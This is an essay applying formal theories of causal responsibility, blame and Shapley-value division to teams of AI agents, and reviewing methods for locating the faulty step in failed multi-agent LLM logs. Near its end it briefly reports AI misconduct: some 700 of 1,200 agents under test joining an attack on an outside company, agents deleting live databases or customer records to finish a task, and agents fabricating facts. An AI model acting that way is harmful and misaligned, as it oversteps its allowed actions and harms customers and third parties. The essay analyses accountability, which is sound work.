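In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each degree is 1. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0.

These degrees add up to about 1.8 in the first election and to 6 in the second, so they are not percentages of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* says that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), it matches how people allocate responsibility, but only qualitatively. For example, people may well hold each voter less responsible for a landslide than for a close win, without assigning each voter a degree of 1/6.

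Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their "degree of responsibility". Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1. So does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, although each could fairly point out that 99 others voted the same way.

The basic formula also ignores how much each agent contributed. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold only 99, and another dumps 100 pounds. Either load would have brought it down, so both people have a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting each contribution by its size, which changes the degrees to 0.9 and 0.1. (In their own version the porch holds 999 pounds. Both loads are then decisive, so by their definition both degrees should be 1, not the 1/2 they give.)

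They also distinguish their measure from legal liability. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at Ned's $100 bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under joint and several liability, however, Ned can collect the full $100 from Suzy, not just $50, if Billy has no money.

The degree of responsibility depends only on what actually happened. Chockler and Halpern account for what an agent knew by defining a degree of *blame*, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which one. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each man has a degree of blame of 1/10.

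The result can depend on whether we calculate it before or after the harm occurs. In another of their examples, Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. A cold costs Glenn $300, so the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once Glenn has a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would not have caught it without the spray. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

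### The cost of acting differently

Neither measure considers what it would have cost the agent to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include this cost. They compare what the agent did with each alternative it had. First they calculate δ, the amount by which the alternative would have reduced the probability of harm, or zero if it would not have reduced it. The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

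δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The extra cost counts as zero if the alternative was cheaper. Whoever applies the formula chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the extra cost reduces the agent's blameworthiness. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

Suppose a coding agent makes an untested change to a database, and the change has a 50 percent chance of losing data. The agent could have run a quick check or a full rehearsal first.

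| Alternative | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Degree if N is 100 | Degree if N is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 10% | $5 | 0.38 | 0.398 |
| Full rehearsal | 0% | $60 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The agent's degree is 0.38 for skipping the quick check if N is 100, and 0.47 for skipping the rehearsal if N is 1,000. The discount matters most in extreme cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Here δ is 1, but the cost is so high that Bob's degree can be close to 0.

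The formula has counterparts to the burden and the probability in the Hand formula, but not to the size of the loss. Equally likely harms give the same degree regardless of severity, unless we choose a larger N for the graver ones. The formula also has no cut-off between reasonable and unreasonable conduct. If the lost data were worth only $100, the Hand formula would not require the rehearsal, which costs $60 and prevents an expected loss of $50. Yet even if the rehearsal were the only alternative, the agent would still have a degree of 0.2. A court would therefore have to decide separately whether the agent was negligent.

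The probabilities can come from the agent's own beliefs or from the beliefs it ought to have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second for a drunk driver who thinks he is safe and a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning about a drug. Calculating the degree both ways would help separate mindless from willful risk-taking, as the two-estimate test does.

An agent also has a separate degree of blameworthiness for each outcome. Suppose six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80 percent chance of surviving but could not help the other five. Someone who does nothing has a degree of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no drawbacks, 0.8 for the sixth.

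### When everyone expects the others to be careless

This approach fails when many agents contribute to one harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If 10 or more of the fishermen overfish, the fish will die out. Each fisherman is almost sure that at least 10 others will overfish, so he thinks his own restraint would make no difference and overfishes too. All the fish die. Each fisherman's belief is correct and his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0, yet the group could have saved the fish.

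Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the blame of the whole group. They take the amount by which the members could have reduced the probability of harm by coordinating, and discount it by the cost of coordinating, as in the formula for one agent. Suppose that sensors on the boats would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 95 to 15 percent. If the sensors cost 200 and N is 1,000, the group's degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the fishermen share no common language and organising them would cost 950, the group's degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.04.

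They then divide the group's blame among its members, and propose three conditions, or axioms, for a fair division:

- **Efficiency.** The members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Shares do not depend on the agents' names, so members in identical positions get equal shares.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, its share in the first situation is at least as large.

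The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. To calculate it, we imagine the agents joining one at a time, record how much each adds, and average over every possible order. If all the fishermen are in the same position, each gets a hundredth of the group's blame.

### A planner, an executor and a checker

Suppose three agents work on a customer's database. A planner P decides what to change, an executor E runs the commands, and a checker C reviews the work. The probability of harm depends on which of them are careless.

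| Careless agents | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody, only P or only C | 0 |
| Only E | 0.2 |
| P and C | 0.1 |
| P and E | 0.5 |
| E and C | 0.6 |
| P, E and C | 1 |

All three were careless, and the customer lost her data. We can first calculate how much each agent could have reduced the risk by being careful while the other two stayed careless. P could have reduced it by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6, E by 0.9, and C by 0.5. These figures add up to 1.8, more than the whole harm, because they partly count the same prevention twice, as either the executor or the checker might have stopped the same faulty command.

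The Shapley value avoids this by adding the agents' carelessness one agent at a time. The table shows how much each agent's carelessness raises the probability of harm in each of the six orders.

| Order | P adds | E adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, E, C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P, C, E | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| E, P, C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| E, C, P | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C, P, E | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, E, P | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
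| **Average** | **0.2** | **0.55** | **0.25** |

The shares add up to 1, the probability of harm when all three are careless. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that being careful has no downside. It also assumes the probabilities are known, although estimating them from real agents' logs is much harder than averaging them. The number of probabilities also grows quickly, from 8 for three agents to 1,024 for ten.

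Dividing 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 by their total is a shortcut that gives shares of 22, 50 and 28 percent, but it fails if no agent could have reduced the risk alone. For example, if harm occurs whenever at least two of three agents are careless, and all three are, then care by any one of them would have changed nothing. The shortcut then divides zero by zero, while the Shapley value gives each agent a third.

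Shares of 20, 55 and 25 percent measure how much each agent's carelessness contributed. If three companies supplied the agents, a court might use the shares to divide the cost among them. If one company ran all three, it would owe the customer the same amount regardless of the shares.

### Whose beliefs to use

In the database example, one set of probabilities applies to everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern also consider a group whose members have different beliefs. A committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. All of them want it to pass, but some may benefit from voting no, for example by pleasing their constituents, as long as it passes without them. Five vote no, and it fails. The members could have pressured each other to vote yes, and each could have changed her own vote, though each of these actions would have had its own drawbacks.

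| Member | Group's blame | Her own share |
|---|---|---|
| Thought each other member 60% likely to vote yes; changing her own vote would have cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| The same, but changing her vote would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Like the first, but thought that pressure would work less well | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Like the first, but thought the others only 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
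| Like the first, but voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The member in the third row thought the group could achieve less, so the group's blame is lower. Her share is slightly higher, because her vote mattered more if pressure was unlikely to work. The member who voted yes still has a small share, since she could have pressed the others harder.

Each row uses one member's beliefs, so the shares in the last column cannot be added together. A court would first need to calculate them all from the same set of beliefs. The obvious choice is what a reasonable member would have believed, which Friedenberg and Halpern allow. Otherwise a member could reduce the group's blame just by being too pessimistic about what the group could have done.

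### Whether the shares are fair

The philosopher David Cooper rejects the idea that blame for what a group did can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern report that he compares such blame to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not in fixed amounts from each. The database example partly supports him, because only 0.2 of the harm comes from one agent's carelessness by itself and the other 0.8 depends on combinations. Averaging over orders is a convention for dividing that 0.8.

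This objection is stronger against dividing blame than against dividing compensation. If several companies must pay for one loss, someone has to choose their shares, and following an explicit convention means treating similar cases alike. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to accidents in which the damage each party does depends on what others did earlier. Ferey and Dehez found that the results fitted some past court decisions.

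*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also objects that agents who contribute more to a task may get more of the blame. Suppose an executor runs 1,000 commands per job, each with an unavoidable 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. Even if it works perfectly, it will cause a failure in about 10 percent of jobs. We would blame it for all of these failures if we compared its conduct with doing nothing, but for none of them if we compared it with a careful executor doing the same job. The three-agent example uses the second comparison, so E has the largest share because its carelessness did the most damage, not because it did the most work.

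The paper's own solution is to judge a system by the standard it ought to meet. It considers an AI model that decides cases when it is confident and passes the rest to a person. If the model makes a mistake that the person would have avoided, the model and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases share the responsibility. They also share it if the person would have made the same mistake but the model never asked. The model may have fallen short by not asking, but asking would not have changed the outcome, and negligence law would not make anyone pay for a failure that had no effect.

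Shares also depend on how we describe the agents. Chockler and Halpern show that treating ten of the voters in the 11–0 election as a single unit raises the remaining voter's degree of responsibility from 1/6 to 1/2. The Shapley value has a similar problem. Suppose A and B cause harm only if both are careless, so each has a share of 1/2. B's owner then replaces B with two agents, and all three are careless.

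| How B's owner divides the work | A's share | Combined share of B's two replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Harm requires A and both replacements to be careless | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Harm requires A and at least one replacement to be careless | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, B's owner reduces its share from 1/2 to 1/3 by running two careless agents instead of one. A court could prevent this by calculating one share per company, however many agents it runs. This works for compensation, but engineers who want to know which component to repair still have to separate the components somehow.

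The shares don't depend on what each agent noticed, which is their most serious limitation for negligence. Suppose the checker saw that the executor was about to delete live records and approved the command to save time, while the other two agents noticed nothing. The checker's share would still be 0.25. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility because they do not know how to combine the last two.

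We could count willful carelessness more heavily. If we double C's 0.25 and rescale the total to 100 percent, P has 16 percent, E 44 and C 40. If we triple it, C has 50 percent and becomes the most responsible. The axioms don't determine which multiplier to use. A Shapley calculation could help jurors decide how strongly each party's conduct was connected to the harm, but they would still have to judge culpability themselves.

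### Measuring the risk itself

We can measure each agent's risk-taking separately instead of deriving fault from causal shares. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, argue that raising the probability of a harm is itself a ground for responsibility, as is causing it. A delivery robot that reverses without checking takes the same risk whether or not somebody is behind it.

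*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) gives one way to measure such risks. In each scenario that might be true, the shortfall is the probability of harm after the agent's choice minus the lowest probability the agent could have achieved. The risk taken is the largest shortfall in any scenario.

Hiller and colleagues describe a self-driving car that meets a deer. The car can try to steer around the deer or drive straight on, which causes a crash if the deer stays put. Suppose steering works 70 percent of the time.

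| Choice | Shortfall if the deer stays | Shortfall if the deer runs off | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around it | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drive straight on | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Neither choice has a risk of 0, because each is worse than the other in one scenario. The 2020 paper calls such an assessment "tragic", since the agent bears some responsibility whatever it does. This seems too harsh a measure of negligence. If we subtract the smaller risk from both, steering scores 0 and driving straight on scores 0.4, so the score measures only the risk the car could have avoided.

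The measure also prevents an agent from excusing itself on the grounds that it expected another agent to act. In another example from Hiller and colleagues, two agents can each run a costly test for a faulty component, and nobody finds the fault if both skip it. Suppose each is 95 percent sure that the other will run the test. Skipping it then raises the probability of missing the fault by only 0.05, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a degree of at most 0.05. But the largest shortfall is 1, because in one scenario the other agent skips the test too. Hiller and colleagues leave out probabilities for other agents' choices partly to rule out this kind of excuse.

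Refusing to excuse reliance on others would have been reasonable at Uber, where each missing safeguard seemed acceptable to anyone who trusted the other safeguards. But it can demand too much elsewhere, since a surgeon may normally rely on a competent nurse to count the sponges, and a driver may rely on others to stop at a red light. A good measure of negligence would excuse reliance when it is reasonable, so it would have to include the probabilities that Hiller and colleagues leave out.

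When agents make several decisions, a measure of responsibility also has to combine the risks. If an agent takes a risk of 0.5 three times, adding the risks gives 1.5, but Hiller and colleagues require a total between 0 and 1, which rules out simple addition. They also prove that their axioms setting a minimum for what one decision can contribute are incompatible with those setting a maximum. They end up with two measures, one for each set of axioms, so anyone using their work has to decide which set matters more.

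### Sequences of decisions

In longer tasks, an agent's early choices affect which choices are available later. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic therefore judge each agent's policy, the rule it follows in every situation, instead of a single act. The blame they divide is the gap between the team's best achievable result and its actual result.

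They test several methods of dividing blame and find a problem with the Shapley value, which can give an agent more blame when it improves the team's result. For example, suppose a planner can write plans for a new tool or an old one, and the executor insists on using the old tool.

| Planner writes for | Success with the old tool | Success with the new tool | Planner's Shapley blame |
|---|---|---|---|
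| The new tool | 0% | 100% | 0.1 |
| The old tool | 20% | 0% | 0.4 |

The planner raises the success rate from 0 to 20 percent by writing for the old tool, but its blame rises from 0.1 to 0.4. This is because the Shapley value also counts what the team could achieve if the executor changed tools, and the planner's new plan limits that. Agents trained to avoid Shapley blame may therefore learn not to adapt to a colleague's mistakes. Triantafyllou and colleagues want methods to be *performance-monotonic*, meaning that an agent's blame never rises when it changes its own policy and the team's result is at least as good as before.

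Blaming each agent for what it could have improved alone meets this condition, but may assign too much or too little blame in total. Another method, the Banzhaf index, gives every group of other agents equal weight instead of averaging over orders. It agrees with the Shapley value in the planner, executor and checker example, but not when three agents are all careless and harm occurs only if at least two are.

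| Method | Blame for each agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| What each could have prevented alone | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a new method that is performance-monotonic and does not assign too much blame, but it leaves some of the blame unassigned. This may suit engineers who want to give agents good incentives, but it is less suitable for a court because somebody must still bear the rest of the victim's loss.

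They also consider cases where investigators are unsure how the agents behaved, and propose that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. They call this rule Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If investigators know only that an agent skips its check between 40 and 90 percent of the time, they should give it the lowest blame compatible with that range. In simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were usually less robust to such uncertainty.

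### Two cars on a snowy road

Some harm may happen even if everyone is careful. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) set aside the probability of such harm before they divide the rest among the agents. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and collide unless at least one stops. If they brake, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Even if both brake, they collide with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

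If neither car brakes, a collision is certain, but only 0.88 of that risk is avoidable. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to divide the avoidable risk between the cars, which gives the first a share of 0.64 and the second 0.24. If both cars brake and still collide, each has a share of 0, as we would expect of cars that took every precaution they could.

The first car has the larger share because it was better able to stop. This seems right if the difference is due to the road surface. If it is due to the brakes, a manufacturer could benefit from fitting worse ones. With brakes so weak that the first car also failed to stop with probability 0.6, each car's share would be 0.32, and the remaining 0.36 would count as unavoidable. The safe-distance formula for self-driving cars instead requires a car with weak brakes to stay further back. A court could remove the incentive by calculating the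 shares as if each car had the brakes that a reasonable manufacturer would have fitted. Mu and Najib do not claim to define moral responsibility, so such a standard is compatible with their calculation.

They also study agents that weigh both their rewards and their share of responsibility, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Suppose braking costs each car $10 in delay and a full unit of responsibility costs $100. The first car should brake whatever the second does, because braking reduces its share by at least 0.48, worth $48. If the first car brakes, braking would reduce the second car's share by only 0.08, worth $8. The second car therefore drives on, and the probability of a collision is 0.2, compared with 0.12 if both braked. If a unit of responsibility cost $200, braking would save the second car $16, and both cars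 would brake.

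## Finding the agent at fault in a team of language models

Dividing responsibility by formula requires knowing what each agent did and what difference it made. For a team of language models, that information has to come from a log of the team's messages and actions, which may run to more than a hundred steps. Since 2025, researchers have been trying to automate the search for the step at which a failed task went wrong. Their methods have improved a lot, but finding that step is a narrower problem than determining fault.

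### How a small mistake travels

In a typical team, one agent divides the task among others, such as one that browses the web and one that writes code. The agents usually take turns, so each step in the log belongs to one agent, and they pass on their results as ordinary text.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team had to count the titles that appeared in both of two film rankings. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table. At step 16, an agent called Assistant compared the rankings and placed *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten, although the table listed it just below *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth. At step 19, the team answered five, but the correct answer was six.

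A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. An agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the other agents then carry on with its result. Someone who knows only that the answer should have been six has to work out whether WebSurfer fetched the wrong table, Assistant misread it, or the final step misreported a correct count. This is harder in longer logs because, as Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) note in *CoLFA*, the relevant steps are mixed in with unrelated work, and agents reword each other's results and sometimes correct them. Finding a false statement in the log is therefore not enough to identify the agent at fault, because a later agent may have corrected it.

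### The decisive error

Who&When, a dataset published in 2025, made it possible to measure how well a method finds the agent at fault. It contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and average 8.7 steps, while the other 58 come from a hand-designed team and average 51.6 steps. Human experts labelled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step.

An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, specify that everything before the corrected step stays as it was and everything after it adjusts to the correction. The responsible agent is the one that made the earliest such error. In the film example, either correcting Assistant's comparison at step 16 or rechecking the table at step 19 would have produced the answer six. Assistant is responsible because step 16 came first.

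This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties, and it fails just as it did in the 11–0 election. If a team adds up the cost of a trip, and one agent misreads the hotel price while another misreads the air fare, correcting either error alone leaves the total wrong, so neither error is decisive.

Whether correcting a step would have saved the run is also usually a guess, because nobody reruns the team to check. Language models vary so much from run to run that the same correction might work only some of the time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) instead estimates how a run's chance of success changes from step to step. In one failed coding run of 51 steps, the decisive step was the 12th and the point of no return was the 20th, but the first explicit sign of failure came at step 35. Across 47 failed runs, the decisive step came a median of 28 percent of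 the way through. The paper classes some failures as a "cliff" and others as "erosion". When a run's chances erode over many steps, naming one step as decisive is close to arbitrary.

### How far experts agree

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a similar dataset of 220 failures. They measured how well their experts agreed before discussing the cases, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step.

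*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement when three experts could flag as many steps as they liked in each of 289 logs. Of the steps flagged by at least one expert, only 16.2 percent were flagged by all three, and 56.1 percent were flagged by just one. Experts who can flag many steps have more chances to disagree than experts who must choose one, so these figures don't mean that the three would usually have named different culprits.

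In one example where the analysts disagree, one thinks the team should have begun by searching the web, and another thinks it was acceptable to begin by writing code. They agree about what happened but not about what a competent agent would have done. In negligence law this would be a dispute about the standard of care, which a closer reading of the log cannot settle.

Which agent is found at fault also depends on how a decisive error is defined. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed it, because until then the team could still have recovered. Suppose the film team had included a checker whose job was to recount the titles, and it had approved the answer of five. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to the checker, but under the Who&When rule it would still be attributed to Assistant. A court would not have to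 choose between them, because both fell short, as Uber and its operator both did in Tempe.

### From 14 percent to about half

The first experiments on Who&When tested three ways for a language model to search a log. The model could read the whole log and name the agent at fault, read one step at a time and stop at the decisive error, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. Halving a 52-step log takes about six questions, whereas reading it step by step can take 52.

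The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 percent for identifying the faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites step accuracies of 25.5 and 8.8 percent on the two parts of the dataset. The step results were poor, since a random guess in a nine-step log is right about 11 percent of the time.

They are now out of date. Deng and colleagues ran the same three methods on all 184 logs with a 2026 model, GLM-5.2. The table compares the results with those of their own method.

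| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Halving | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Part of the improvement comes from better models, since halving alone now finds more than twice as many decisive steps as the best method of 2025. The rest comes from the way DeFA organises the search:

1. It maps which steps used which earlier instructions and results.
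2. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspect step got its information, and whether later steps adopted, worsened or corrected the result.
4. It asks a model which correction would have rescued the run.

When one agent uses another's work, BLADE checks whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In one of its examples, a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A map of which agents used whose work would connect the two steps without showing which one was wrong. Adding BLADE's checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over the map alone. Without being given the correct answer to the task, BLADE found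 the decisive step in 54 percent of the short logs and 31 percent of the long ones.

CoLFA works backwards from the final answer and gives the model full records only of the steps that seem to have shaped that answer, with a brief overview of the rest. Luo and colleagues tested it on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps. They report that it located the step at fault slightly more accurately than any of ten earlier methods, while processing 66 to 90 percent less text than the most accurate of them. The ten did not include DeFA, so it is unclear whether CoLFA or DeFA is more accurate.

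Asking the strongest models directly now works nearly as well on short logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra found the faulty step in 52.4 percent of short logs. The best result on long logs was 39.3 percent, from Claude Opus 4.8. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long logs, so one more correct answer would add 3.6 points.

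Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on smaller models' internal activations to test whether the models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the step containing the error in 47.6 percent of short logs, compared with 14.3 percent for the best way of asking the model. This resembles the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it in the tests of software agents. But experts had labelled the training logs, so the classifiers may partly have learned what kind of step experts tend to choose.

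### What the scores leave out

DeFA identified the correct agent in 72.3 percent of logs and the correct step in 52.7 percent, so in about one log in five it identified the right agent but the wrong step. This error matters little to an engineer, who will look through that agent's other steps anyway. But a negligence claim depends on a particular careless act that caused the harm, and evidence about a different act does not prove it.

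Higher scores on a newer dataset, *Who&When Pro*, call for some caution. Its designers made its 12,326 failed runs by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) reports that they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. This is an advantage because nobody has to guess whether the run would have succeeded without the error. On a sample of 300 text logs, DeFA found the step with the inserted error 80.3 percent of the time.

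But inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones do not. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs from one kind of team, the inserted step was the only one that did not match the team's progress record. They removed that record before testing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a similar problem with models trained on the dataset's labels. For one text-game agent, these models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, largely by detecting where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When the researchers added more reasoning after that point, the trained models lost up to 99 points.

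Even an imperfect search may change what reasonable care requires of a company. An expert in the study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes to annotate a long log. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE examined all 1,228 of its logs for about $1.90 in total. A company can hardly claim that investigating its agents' failures was too expensive, although it will still need people to check the results.

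### Why a decisive error is not yet a fault

These methods were designed for debugging, where naming one step is useful because it gives an engineer a place to start. But agents often share fault. If Assistant misread the table and a checker approved the result, naming only one of them assigns the other no responsibility. A Shapley calculation could divide the responsibility between them, but a single log does not contain the probabilities the calculation requires.

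The search also covers only the agents in the log. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that a study of more than 1,600 runs found poor coordination and system design to be as harmful as the errors of individual models. If the designers of the film team never arranged for anyone to check a count, that decision is not among the logged steps. A method that must name an agent will still blame one in the log, just as the driver in Tempe was held legally responsible.

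A task can fail without causing wrongful harm. Most of these logs come from standard sets of test questions, where the only consequence of failure is a wrong answer. Harm caused by an agent that completes its task is a more serious problem, because nobody would search its log for a failure. For example, an agent might clear an error by deleting a customer's records and then finish the task.

The decisive step may also have been reasonable when the agent took it. Suppose an agent takes a hotel's opening date from the hotel's own website, which is right 99 times in 100 but wrong this time. Checking a second source would have cost $1, and a wrong date costs the user $20. The expected loss from skipping the check is 20 cents, less than the cost of the check, so the Hand formula does not require it, even though correcting the date would have saved the task. Conversely, an agent that invents a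 date without looking is careless even if another agent corrects it later. The newer methods deal with part of this problem. CoLFA has its model judge each step by what the agent knew and had to do at that point, which is close to asking what a reasonable agent would have done, but it does not account for the cost of precautions.

Another difficulty is deciding how far back to look for the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, the earliest point where the run went wrong in a way that led to the failure. In 25 of its 95 failed runs, the origin was a fabrication. An agent that makes up a fact falls short of any plausible standard of care, so in those runs the origin may be better evidence of fault than the decisive step.

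### Records that a fair division needs

To judge an agent by what it knew, an investigator needs a log of what it received. The logs in Who&When mostly contain the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 logs and concluded that in at least 21 percent of them, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from TraceElephant's logs, step accuracy fell from 30 to 17 percent.

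TraceElephant's full records include the task and, for each agent, its instructions and tools, the text it received, its reply and the results of its tool calls. Dividing legal responsibility would require this information and more.

| Record | What it should contain | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent took each step, which copy it was and which company ran it | Only people and companies can pay |
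| Messages | Everything each agent received and sent, in order | An agent cannot ignore a warning that never reached it |
| Permissions | What each agent was able to do, what it was allowed to do, and who decided this | A deployer may have given an agent access that it did not need |
| Versions | The exact model, instructions and tools in use at the time | Rerunning a newer version tests a different agent |

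In the Replit case, for example, the messages could be evidence that the agent was at fault, and the permissions could be evidence against whoever had left it able to delete a live database.

Investigators also need exact versions to rerun a team from the disputed step, as they could with a single coding agent. On TraceElephant, rerunning modestly raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step, from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. Investigators can also use reruns to estimate how often a correction would have worked.

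The company that keeps the records may also be the defendant, which gives it a reason to keep few of them. A court could presume that the missing records would have counted against the company, as the European Union's directive does when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence.

### Shares among copies of one model

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test joined an attack on an outside company, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is hard to say what an individual share of responsibility would mean if such agents were near-identical copies of one model.

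If 700 copies played the same part, then by symmetry each has a 700th of the total responsibility. But each share would halve if twice as many copies had done the same damage, so for compensation a court should again calculate one share for the whole company.

Blame is also hard to divide among copies of the same model. Suppose 100 copies are placed in exactly the same situation, and 58 join an attack while 42 hold back. The copies that held back were no more careful than the others, because all 100 had the same disposition and only chance determined which of them acted on it. They are like two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom hits somebody. The 58 percent rate needs correcting, and it is a property of the model, not of any one copy.

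Copies in a real incident have usually received different messages, so chance may not explain why some join and others hold back. If most of the copies that held back had received a reminder of their limits, for instance, engineers could give the reminder to fresh copies and measure whether the rate of joining falls. This is a better use of individual records than assigning each copy a share of responsibility, but it is possible only if someone has kept the messages.

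Copies of the same model also provide weak evidence about each other's faults. A study by In and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model disagreed about the cause of a failure much less than answers from different models did. Combining models from different companies also brought the results closer to the experts' rankings. A copy can still be useful as a checker, as the experiment by Tang and colleagues showed. But the mistakes of two copies are unlikely to be independent, like those of two car sensors in heavy rain, so a company that relies on a copy should measure how often both miss the same danger.

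Dividing responsibility between the developer and the firms that use a model matters more when different firms run the copies. Suppose ten firms each use the same model to manage their customers' records, and a flaw in the model makes it delete records it should keep. The developer's conduct contributed to all ten accidents, but each firm chose its own permissions and checks. If nine firms required a person to approve deletions and the tenth did not, the tenth should bear a larger share of its own customers' losses, even though its copy behaved the same way as the other nine.
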